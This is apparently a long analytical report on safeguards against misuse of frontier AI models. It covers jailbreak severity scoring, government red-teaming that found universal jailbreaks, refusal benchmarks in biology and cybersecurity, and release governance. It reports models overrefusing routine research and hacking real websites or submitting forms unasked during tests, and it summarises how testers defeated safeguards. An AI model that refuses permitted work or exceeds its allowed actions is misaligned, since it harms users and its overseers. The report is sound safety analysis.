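The blogger thezvi argued that the fix officials demanded was impossible. A model that is good at repairing code has to be good at finding what is wrong with it, so he thought nobody could block the technique without making Fable 5 worse at programming. Anthropic did block the technique, but partly in the way he predicted, by blocking more ordinary programming as well. Within days of the model's return, users complained about restricted coding and blocked questions on basic biology, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article that discloses a tie to Amazon's board.

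The government was right that Fable 5's safeguards had a gap, but that alone was a weak reason to withdraw the model, because every hosted model has gaps. The government needed to show that this gap let attackers do something new, and it published no standard for judging that.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Anthropic responded by drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

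| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can do the same with other available tools | The answers speed up even expert hackers |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or the finder keeps it confidential | It is already public |

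The four scores add up to a level between 0 (informational) and 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that adds no capability is rated level 0, whatever its other scores. Amazon's technique would therefore be level 0 if Anthropic's tests were right.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

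The scale measures the right thing, but the result depends heavily on which other tools the assessor counts as available. As open-weight models improve, jailbreaks of hosted models will get lower scores even though attackers have more help. Secrecy is also a weak reason for a low score, since a confidential technique can leak suddenly. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that would have rated the June jailbreak as trivial. However, the scope for self-serving scores is limited because a developer may raise the calculated level if it seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it.

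Outsiders also need a safe way to report what they find. Anthropic set up a programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber safeguards that pays nothing but lets anyone take part without signing a confidentiality agreement. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes it as unusually transparent, because researchers can publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic and can warn other affected companies. But the programme doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, and most AI companies leave jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes.

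### How long safeguards withstand experts

The best independent evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, whose staff attack hosted models with the developers' cooperation. By December 2025 they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

Safeguards were getting harder to defeat, though. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert defeated the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, but needed more than seven hours and a new technique for the second. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

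Progress was uneven. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and safeguards were usually weaker outside biology. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. The institute thinks a system's resistance depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into defending it.

In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is much longer than the 10 minutes the earlier biology test took, but a criminal group could easily spend a working day on the same task. Testers can also automate much of the work. In another test, they sent a chatbot thousands of machine-written prompts until it gave instructions for making a biological weapon.

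A safeguard that resists attack for only a few hours is still useful, because the host can repair the weakness and an attacker then has to find another technique. The institute tells developers what it has found so that they can make these repairs. The delay also gives defenders time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available.

Developers now search for jailbreaks in their own models on a very large scale. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours of computing on an A100 chip to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. For Fable 5, Anthropic counted thousands of hours of testing by its own staff, the American and British governments and private organisations. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June, though Anthropic expects that someone eventually will. This is encouraging, but testers have limited time, so their failure to find one doesn't show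 whether a determined state would succeed.

Hosting a model makes strong safeguards possible but doesn't guarantee them, and some hosted models rarely refuse harmful requests even without a jailbreak. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 15 openly harmful requests about biology, sending each request five times. Seven models refused every time, including GPT-5.5 and all four Claude models in the test. But OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused only 11% of the time and Amazon's Nova Pro only 9%.

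### What biologists lose

Researchers who use AI for biology often need help with subjects that sound dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocks every question about toxins would also block research like this.

To measure how often models refuse harmless requests and accept harmful ones, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard. In one concealed case, the user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file reveals that the protein is toxic. The researchers ran each task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that operates it. The combinations refused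 between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with concealed hazards, and nearly all refused the routine tasks more often.

Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the models had examined the data. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. Filters seem to react to words such as "pathogen" and miss hazards hidden in files. When the researchers asked models to judge the safety of a task rather than carry it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the concealed hazards, up from 13%. This small improvement is based on few cases because the filters had blocked so many requests.

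The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filters, because the researchers worded the hazardous tasks to avoid suspicious terms. They also accept that a cautious company might reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks. Several of them work for LatchBio, which ran the tests on its platform and stands to gain if biologists can use AI freely. Even so, a safeguard that blocks published research and misses a toxin in the attached file is hard to defend.

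Weidener and colleagues at Applied Scientific Intelligence found an even wider range, with refusal rates from under 1% to about 95% across 19 models. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests, which differed mainly in the target within each set. One target was a harmless human protein, one came from a more dangerous microbe, and one was a toxin or came from a tightly controlled organism.

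A high refusal rate is a poor measure of safety, because a model can reach it by refusing everything. The researchers therefore also calculated a score called Youden's J:

J = share of the riskiest requests refused − share of the harmless requests refused

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing, and 1 if it sorts requests perfectly by risk. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more of the safer requests than earlier versions did, but no more of the riskiest ones, and scored 65% lower. But the riskiest requests in this test also had a legitimate research purpose, so a model can raise its score by refusing some scientists who have good reasons to ask.

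*BioTIER* (2026), a test of 52 models, found that models can refuse more high-risk requests without refusing more biology requests in general, so the results above don't prove that better protection always requires more false positives. Moving a classifier's threshold reduces either missed high-risk requests or false positives but increases the other, whereas a classifier that is more accurate on biology can reduce both.

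Even a low rate of false positives can ruin long tasks. Researchers increasingly use AI agents that design a protein, test it in simulation and revise it over many steps. A person in a chat can rephrase a blocked question, but a single refusal may stop an agent that is working overnight. If a classifier wrongly blocked 1% of steps at random, a task with 50 steps would have a 39% chance of being blocked at least once.

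### What security workers lose

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests from a competition in which American students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, yet three models refused 12.2% of them overall. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure, 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, and none of those about analysing logs.

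Words that attackers also use, such as "exploit" and "payload", made a refusal much more likely. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained such words and 11.2% of the others. Saying that the work was authorised also made a refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, and 13.7% of the same requests after the researchers removed the mention.

A model should not rely on a user's statement about their work, because anyone can type one. But treating the statement as evidence of bad intent punishes users for being open. Trusted access programmes solve part of this problem by checking the claim outside the conversation.

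The three models date from 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to today's products. The Scale AI researchers also counted vague answers as refusals and detected them by searching for particular phrases. The underlying problem remains, though, since Anthropic's own list for Fable 5 includes many everyday security tasks that the company deliberately blocks.

### Loosening the safeguards

Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5. Its tests suggested the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and building a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A broad filter at launch is a sensible choice for a developer determined to release a model, provided the developer later narrows it.

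In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which biology requests are dangerous, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, the system then switched to a weaker model about 85% less often. Most of the benefit goes to people who ask about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 therefore isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

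The next version brought a similar change for security work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions by the cyber safeguards per session in its coding tool. Part of this drop comes from a policy change, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software flaws, though it still may not write exploits. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for the new safeguards, which is a weaker claim than saying nobody has found any jailbreak.

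False positives also affect people who work on neither biology nor security. On AutomationBench, a test of ordinary business tasks, Fable 5 scored 17.1% and Opus 5 scored 26.9%, although Opus models are normally weaker than Fable models. Fable 5 received a zero whenever its safeguards intervened. Opus 5 is also newer, so the safeguards may not explain the whole difference, but Anthropic acknowledges that they probably lowered Fable 5's score.

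All these drawbacks are at least visible to the user. At its launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard against people who use it to develop competing AI models. This safeguard made answers less effective without any notice to the user or switch to another model. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Willison (2026), who thought it was the first time the company had announced such silent interventions. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model made a mistake or Anthropic weakened the answer on purpose, so false positives are very hard to notice, report or correct.

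## How developers test models before and during deployment

Developers learn what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold mainly by running their own tests. Most large developers describe these tests in a frontier safety policy, which lists the dangerous abilities the company looks for and what it will do if it finds one. Such policies became common after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and nearly all of them cover hacking and weapons of mass destruction, according to Zhang. Anthropic also publishes a long report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July and discloses several failures by the company.

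### Deciding what to look for

Testers first write threat scenarios, which describe who might misuse the model, for what purpose and by which steps. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two scenarios about misuse. In one, people with an undergraduate science degree use a model to make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. In the other, a well-funded team uses a model in place of rare experts to design a new kind. The policy's remaining scenarios concern sabotage by models and AI dramatically speeding up research.

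Hacking is not on Anthropic's core list of dangers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi finds this odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough. Anthropic tests its models for hacking and restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability, but dangers outside the core list get less public analysis.

Real cases of misuse can show developers what their tests have missed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes people who abused the company's models between December 2025 and August 2026. The company's investigators tried to estimate how much AI had added to the speed, scale and depth of each attack. They think the main danger is that AI helps attackers move through every stage of an intrusion faster and with fewer resources. They consider its ability to write exploits in bulk a lesser danger. A developer that tests only exploit writing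 would therefore miss much of what attackers gain from AI.

### Measuring ability

Developers measure dangerous abilities in three main ways. In automated tests, a computer sets the tasks and scores the answers, so developers can cheaply repeat them for every version. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how good that help is. Uplift trials, which compare how people perform with and without the model, come closest to real misuse but are much slower and more expensive.

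Tests of a model's abilities need a version that doesn't refuse requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, could not finish its hacking test of Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. This suggests the refusals work but shows little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. Developers avoid this problem by training a copy to comply, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

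Testing such copies is risky, as OpenAI learned when its models broke into Hugging Face. That incident prompted other companies to check their own past tests. According to thezvi, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which models had unintended internet access and found three incidents of models hacking real websites, which nobody at the company had noticed at the time.

A high score on these tests is more informative than a low one. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A simple calculation shows part of the reason. Suppose a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, and each attempt has the same independent chance p of success. A model with p = 3% would still fail every time in about one test out of 20:

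(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The testers therefore can't confidently rule out a 3% success rate. At that rate, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Developers find it harder to rule out danger as models improve. After extensive tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently say that the model would not help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Zhang quotes the company's warning that it may soon be difficult or impossible to use current methods to give a clear assurance about the next level of ability.

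### Attacking the safeguards

Testers then put the safeguards back and try to get past them. OpenAI and Anthropic did this on a very large scale for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. Anthropic also wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all participants in its reward programmes combined. This goal is useful because the company can check it by counting the jailbreaks that outsiders find but its staff missed.

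The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the most serious failure in the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not work on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records of suspicious requests. Many of the outside firms that vetted the contractors could not have stopped even a fairly unskilled attacker from getting hired.

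After Anthropic discovered the gap, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from other red-teaming, and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations and found no clear misuse. Serious harm is therefore unlikely, although the search would have missed any dangerous conversation that Sonnet 5 did not flag.

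Anthropic published its previous Risk Report in February, while the gap was still open, and had not considered that misuse could happen on the contractor platforms. It has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low, and it accepts that the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the failure, but the episode shows that even a detailed safety report can overlook a route that tens of thousands of people use.

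### Review before internal use

A developer's staff usually use a new model before the public does. Internal versions may have fewer safeguards, so a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen login could misuse them. The Risk Report describes a review that Anthropic conducts before it deploys a model internally. After deployment, some of the company's systems block dangerous actions immediately, and others search records of staff use.

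Outsiders know least about the stage when only a developer's own staff use a model. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already assessed. Staff can therefore use such a model for weeks before the public hears of it. The August report disclosed Model 2, an internal model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic has no plans to release. According to The Next Web, Model 2 had not gone through all the tests Anthropic runs before a release.

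### Who can stop a release

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk assessment and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. They need both bodies' approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the marginal, or added, risk being low because other companies' models would pose much of the danger anyway.

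The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar structure. A staff group called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or their appointee decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.AI helped write, tells developers to suspend the release of a model in the red zone but lets them judge whether a model belongs there.

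| Developer | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, which must approve arguments that rely heavily on marginal risk |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or an appointee | Board |
| Z.AI | The company | No outsider under the framework, which is voluntary |

At all three companies, the people who decide whether to release a model also benefit if the release succeeds. A board can correct them only if it hears about a problem in time and is willing to delay a product. None of the companies gives an outside tester a veto.

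Employees can act as another check. Anthropic promises to show the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, to accept anonymous complaints, and not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. Staff who know what the company left out can object to a misleading report, but they cannot block a release.

### Testing after release

A host can keep testing a model while people are using it. It can check its records for misuse, pay outsiders who report jailbreaks, and fix the problems that turn up. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, a nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks that got past the safeguards of two hosted models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

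Developers can take much longer to find an incident than to end it. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. Anthropic's monitoring had failed to catch them. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes, but the flaw had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it had given access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers.

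After an incident, the developer also has to warn the people affected. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions nobody had asked for, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved American government websites, so Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. These were accidents rather than misuse, but victims of misuse need the same kind of warning.

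An update can make earlier test results unreliable. New tools or better agent software can make a model more capable even if its weights stay the same, and a revised classifier may let through requests that the old one blocked. Anthropic promises a new risk analysis whenever it releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model it has already analysed. This is a good rule because small improvements since the last analysis will eventually add up to enough to require a new one. The company reports changes to its safeguards separately, usually in its next Risk Report, so the public may not learn of a weaker safeguard until months later.

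If a repair isn't enough, the host can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. It can also take smaller steps, such as removing one tool, limiting access to verified users or sending risky requests to a weaker model. These options make it reasonable to release a hosted model while some questions remain open, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to answer them before release.

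### Testing before the weights are public

An open-weight developer has to do nearly all of its testing before release. Because other people will alter the published model, it also has to test the kinds of modified versions they might make. The most important test is hostile fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI carried out on gpt-oss. The developer also needs to test ordinary fine-tuning, which can weaken safeguards too.

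The developer must also allow for tools that improve after release. The hypothetical company from earlier set its yellow line at 20 simulated break-ins out of 100 and was willing to publish a model whose altered copy completed 15. A year later, new agent software might enable the same weights to complete 25. The model would then be over the line, and the company could not recall it.

Developers can reduce this problem by testing with the best tools available, allowing many attempts, and leaving a margin for future improvement in the tools. To estimate the margin, they could test last year's models with this year's tools. The estimate will be uncertain, but leaving no margin assumes that the tools won't improve. If new tools typically add 10 break-ins a year and the limit is 20, a company that wants its model to stay below the limit for two years should publish only if the altered copy now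 completes fewer than zero. Since that is impossible, the company has to accept a shorter period, make the model less capable at hacking, or keep the weights private.

After publishing a model, the developer can still retest it when better tools appear. If the results are worse than expected, the developer can warn defenders and change its plans for the next model.

### Describing the attacker

A test result is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of attacker the testers had in mind. Zhang finds that developers often leave this vague, and proposes that they describe the attacker by six attributes before testing begins. Each attribute has several levels, based on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Zhang compares this to medical researchers publishing their analysis plan before a trial. Describing the attacker in advance makes it harder for a company to see an alarming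 result and then decide that real attackers would be too poor or too unskilled to achieve it.

Anthropic's policy doesn't use these attributes, but its two descriptions of weapon makers can be sorted into them.

| Attribute | Maker of a known weapon | Designer of a new weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic | Not given separately |
| Prior domain knowledge | Undergraduate degree in science or engineering, for example | Help from recent PhDs from leading programmes |
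| Organisational capacity | An individual or group | A well-resourced team |
| Operational infrastructure | Not given | Not given |
| Financial capacity | Not given | Millions of dollars |
| Time horizon | Not given | Not given |

The result of a safeguard test could change if testers spent longer on it. Testers who stop after a day are assuming that an attacker would too. That may be reasonable for a hosted model, because the host can close the attacker's account. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep trying for a year, so the length of testing matters much more for an open release.

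A test that assumes one novice working alone would understate the danger, because a skilled group can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for novices to use. For open weights, testers should therefore assume that an expert has altered the model, and then measure how much the altered model helps people at each skill level.

### The pause in autumn 2026

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause will last until the classifiers improve.

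Amodei announced other restrictions in the same essay, and some news reports confused them with the pause in releases. The six-week delay applies to pretraining the next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on this delay, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the waiting period in the last row of the table.

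| What Anthropic restricted | Reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers below the company's standard | Until they improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | No date in the announcement |
| Pretraining of the next model | Better alignment and protection of the weights against theft | At least six weeks, from November to January |
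| Using a newly trained frontier model for research on future models | A first step towards limiting how fast AI improves itself | 14 days, as an experiment |

The pause in releases is the decision that bears directly on misuse. It is good evidence that a failed safeguard test can delay Anthropic's products, because the company loses revenue when it postpones a release. But the sentence that disclosed the pause left out which models were affected, how the standard was defined and how far the classifiers fell short of it. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the standard is strict enough, and when releases resume, they won't be able to tell whether Anthropic has met it.

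Anthropic also had reasons to look careful. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares had begun trading that month, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had recently declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This suggests that looking cautious did not do much harm to the company's standing with shareholders, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours about an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption were circulating at the time.

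The pretraining delay is harder to assess. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Amodei partly answers this by pointing out that six weeks is a long time when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, according to Nolan, which would be a large commitment if the aim were only to make a good impression.

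An open-weight developer with the same problem would have had to make the model itself less dangerous or wait until defenders were ready, because better classifiers would not have solved it.

### How commercial pressure affects the rules

Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Anthropic's policy has become more dependent on what its competitors do. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't.

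Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a serious argument, but any company can use it. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each company could then cite the other as a reason to relax its own requirements. Anthropic does promise to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. That promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which is when commercial pressure is greatest.

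The company also chooses what counts as a dangerous result. Between its two Risk Reports, Anthropic reworded its threshold for new kinds of weapons to cover models that can substitute for scarce experts, rather than models that significantly help attackers. Anthropic says its models may provide significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but writing a rule in advance is less useful if the company changes it when its models are close to breaking it. thezvi expects leading companies to modify or ignore any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, although he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release.

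### What stays unpublished

Long reports can still omit important results. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In August, Anthropic tried an unusual check on these choices by giving Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asking it whether part of the draft Risk Report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew.

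After 24 minutes, the model produced a review that called the text candid and largely faithful but criticised one part as too reassuring. It also objected that Anthropic had removed all details of an incident that was among the most informative about its models' behaviour. Anthropic published the review and called the criticisms fair, but did not restore the details. A company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent auditor, but a human auditor can use its specific objections to decide where to look.

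A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered about the hacking incidents in its tests. The questions include which models and what period the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three known incidents were the only ones.

### What outside testers see

The quality of an outside review depends partly on how much information the reviewer can access. When the evaluator METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February report, it had a version containing five passages that the public version omitted, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For the August report, METR's staff had much less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*,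 describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's report.

Anthropic had the right to veto the August review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But readers can't know how many critical reviews a company with this right has blocked, or how many reviewers softened a draft to avoid a veto.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report both covers a model that can largely automate AI research and leaves out important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish their concerns as long as they protect confidential information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review at any time. It did not do so for the August report, which was a missed opportunity because that report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a major safeguard.

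Access has improved since then. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators inside the company, and wants the law to require this of other developers. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and reports that their access to the models is similar to employees' access. They can therefore notice problems that the company would not think to report. Outsiders can rely more on these evaluators if they may also publish their findings without the company's permission.

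### Developers without a framework, and government testers

Some developers publish much less. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 without a safety framework and did not answer questions from TechCrunch, a technology news site, according to The Next Web. In SaferAI's tests, the model refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that could also serve an attacker. Z.AI's practice has since improved. It helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues and staged the release of GLM-5.3. Google has a published framework, but the jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro show that the model's safeguards were still weak.

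Government institutes don't sell models, which is one reason to trust their results more. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States can also compare several companies' models with the same test, as they did with Kimi K3. Their results have sometimes been awkward for developers. For example, the British institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025. But governments also want their own AI industries to succeed, and an institute that needs a company's permission to test a hosted model has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

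Once a model's weights are public, the institutes can test it without permission, but they would need to receive it earlier for their results to affect its release. Testing before release matters most for open models, but The Next Web reports that the American government's voluntary review of frontier models did not yet include open ones in August 2026.

### Protecting people who report faults

Invited testers will miss some faults that independent researchers could find. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that the arrangements for reporting flaws in AI systems are far behind those in software security. They propose standard report forms together with rules that researchers must follow, disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and protect researchers legally, and a system for passing reports to everyone affected.

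Legal protection matters because testing a safeguard looks much like misuse. A researcher who sends a hosted model hundreds of requests for dangerous help may be breaking the provider's terms, and automated monitoring may close the account. The researcher might also worry about a lawsuit. Under a safe harbour, the provider promises not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow its rules. Without this promise, cautious researchers are likely to avoid testing the most dangerous subjects.

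An attacker could claim to be a researcher. To limit this risk, a company could require researchers to register first, report flaws promptly and keep harmful answers private, and it could withdraw protection from anyone who didn't. A successful test involving biological weapons may produce dangerous instructions, so it would be sensible to admit only vetted researchers to these tests. A company can't promise that the government won't prosecute a researcher, so full protection would need a change in the law or a clear policy from prosecutors.

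Sharing jailbreak reports among developers is important because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models. A researcher who tells only one developer leaves users of other companies' models exposed, while publishing the technique immediately would help attackers. A shared reporting centre could warn every affected developer privately and agree on a publication date.

Researchers who test downloaded weights don't risk losing an account, though a licence may still restrict what they do. They have difficulty finding someone who can act on a flaw they report. The original developer can avoid the flaw in its next model, and companies that host the current model can add a classifier. If the flaw makes certain attacks easier, the organisations at risk can strengthen their defences. A reporting system for open weights therefore has to reach hosting companies and likely targets as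 well as the original developer.

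## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

A warning about a dangerous ability helps only if the people at risk can act on it before attackers do. Supporters of open weights expect wide access to help defenders act in time. In the July 2026 letter, Microsoft and the other signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.

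Dario Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but in the reply that Anthropic published, he wrote that it was "at least as likely" that broad access would help attackers more. He was especially worried about biology, where a capable model might let people quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He expected defence to take years even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use.

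Both sides agree that defenders need good models. A programme for vetted users, such as Anthropic's Glasswing, can give defenders these models without giving them to criminals. The case for publishing the weights therefore also depends on whether the defenders whom no such programme will reach would prevent more harm than the extra attackers would cause. The answer differs a lot between kinds of attack.

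### Software, viruses and fake images

| | Software flaws | Biological weapons | Sexual images of children or of people who did not consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast can someone build a defence? | Often in days, once somebody finds the flaw | Months to years for a new vaccine | Platforms can detect and remove images, but only after someone makes them |
| Who must install it? | Everyone who runs the software | Health services and much of the population | Platforms and hosting companies, since the victim can't |
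| How many attackers must succeed? | Usually one for each organisation harmed | One, if the disease spreads | One for each victim |
| Can people reverse the harm? | Often, from backups, though not leaked records | No | No, because copies keep circulating |

The signatories' argument is strongest for software. Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, but a software maker has the source code, can scan a program before selling it, and can protect every customer with one fix. If the maker first fixes every flaw that a model can find, an attacker with the same model will find none.

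Existing software is a long way from that state, because the volunteers who maintain much of it can't repair flaws as fast as models find them. Giving more people a capable model would uncover more flaws but wouldn't give these volunteers more time. Models can write many of the repairs, but someone still has to test them and customers have to install them. Attackers can also learn from each published repair where the flaw was, and use a model such as GLM-5.3 to turn it cheaply into a working exploit. Wide access to hacking ability could therefore favour attackers for the first few years and defenders after that.

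In biology, Amodei has the better argument. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most of the world's population waited longer for a dose. The number of potential attackers also matters more, because a single success could be enough. If n people each have an independent chance q of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

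P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 people have the will and the means to attempt an attack with a contagious virus, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding each year. The chance of a successful attack is then about 1% a year. If wide access raises the number of people to 1,000, the chance rises to about 63%. Better defences that halved each person's chance would lower it only to about 39%. The same calculation applies to hacking, but most break-ins harm one organisation, while a contagious virus could reach every country.

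Biology also has fewer defenders who need the most dangerous abilities. Vaccine developers, public health agencies and companies that make DNA to order could apply for vetted access, though a laboratory in a poor country might find this hard. Publishing the weights therefore helps defenders less in biology than in software, where almost every organisation has computer systems to protect.

Amodei's argument depends on models being able to help people through the laboratory work. The models tested in the mid-2025 laboratory trial gave novices no clear advantage, but models have improved since.

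For fake sexual images, wide access clearly helps offenders more than defenders. The person depicted gains nothing from having the model that produced the image. Platforms and the police can use AI to recognise such images, but this requires a classifier, which can be provided without publishing an image generator. Casper reports that offenders already prefer open models.

A developer can't always publish the ability that helps defenders and withhold the one that helps attackers. The same language model may repair code and advise on growing a virus. Unless the developer has filtered out or removed the biological knowledge, the benefits to software security have to be large enough to justify the biological risk too.

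### Recorded misuse in 2025 and 2026

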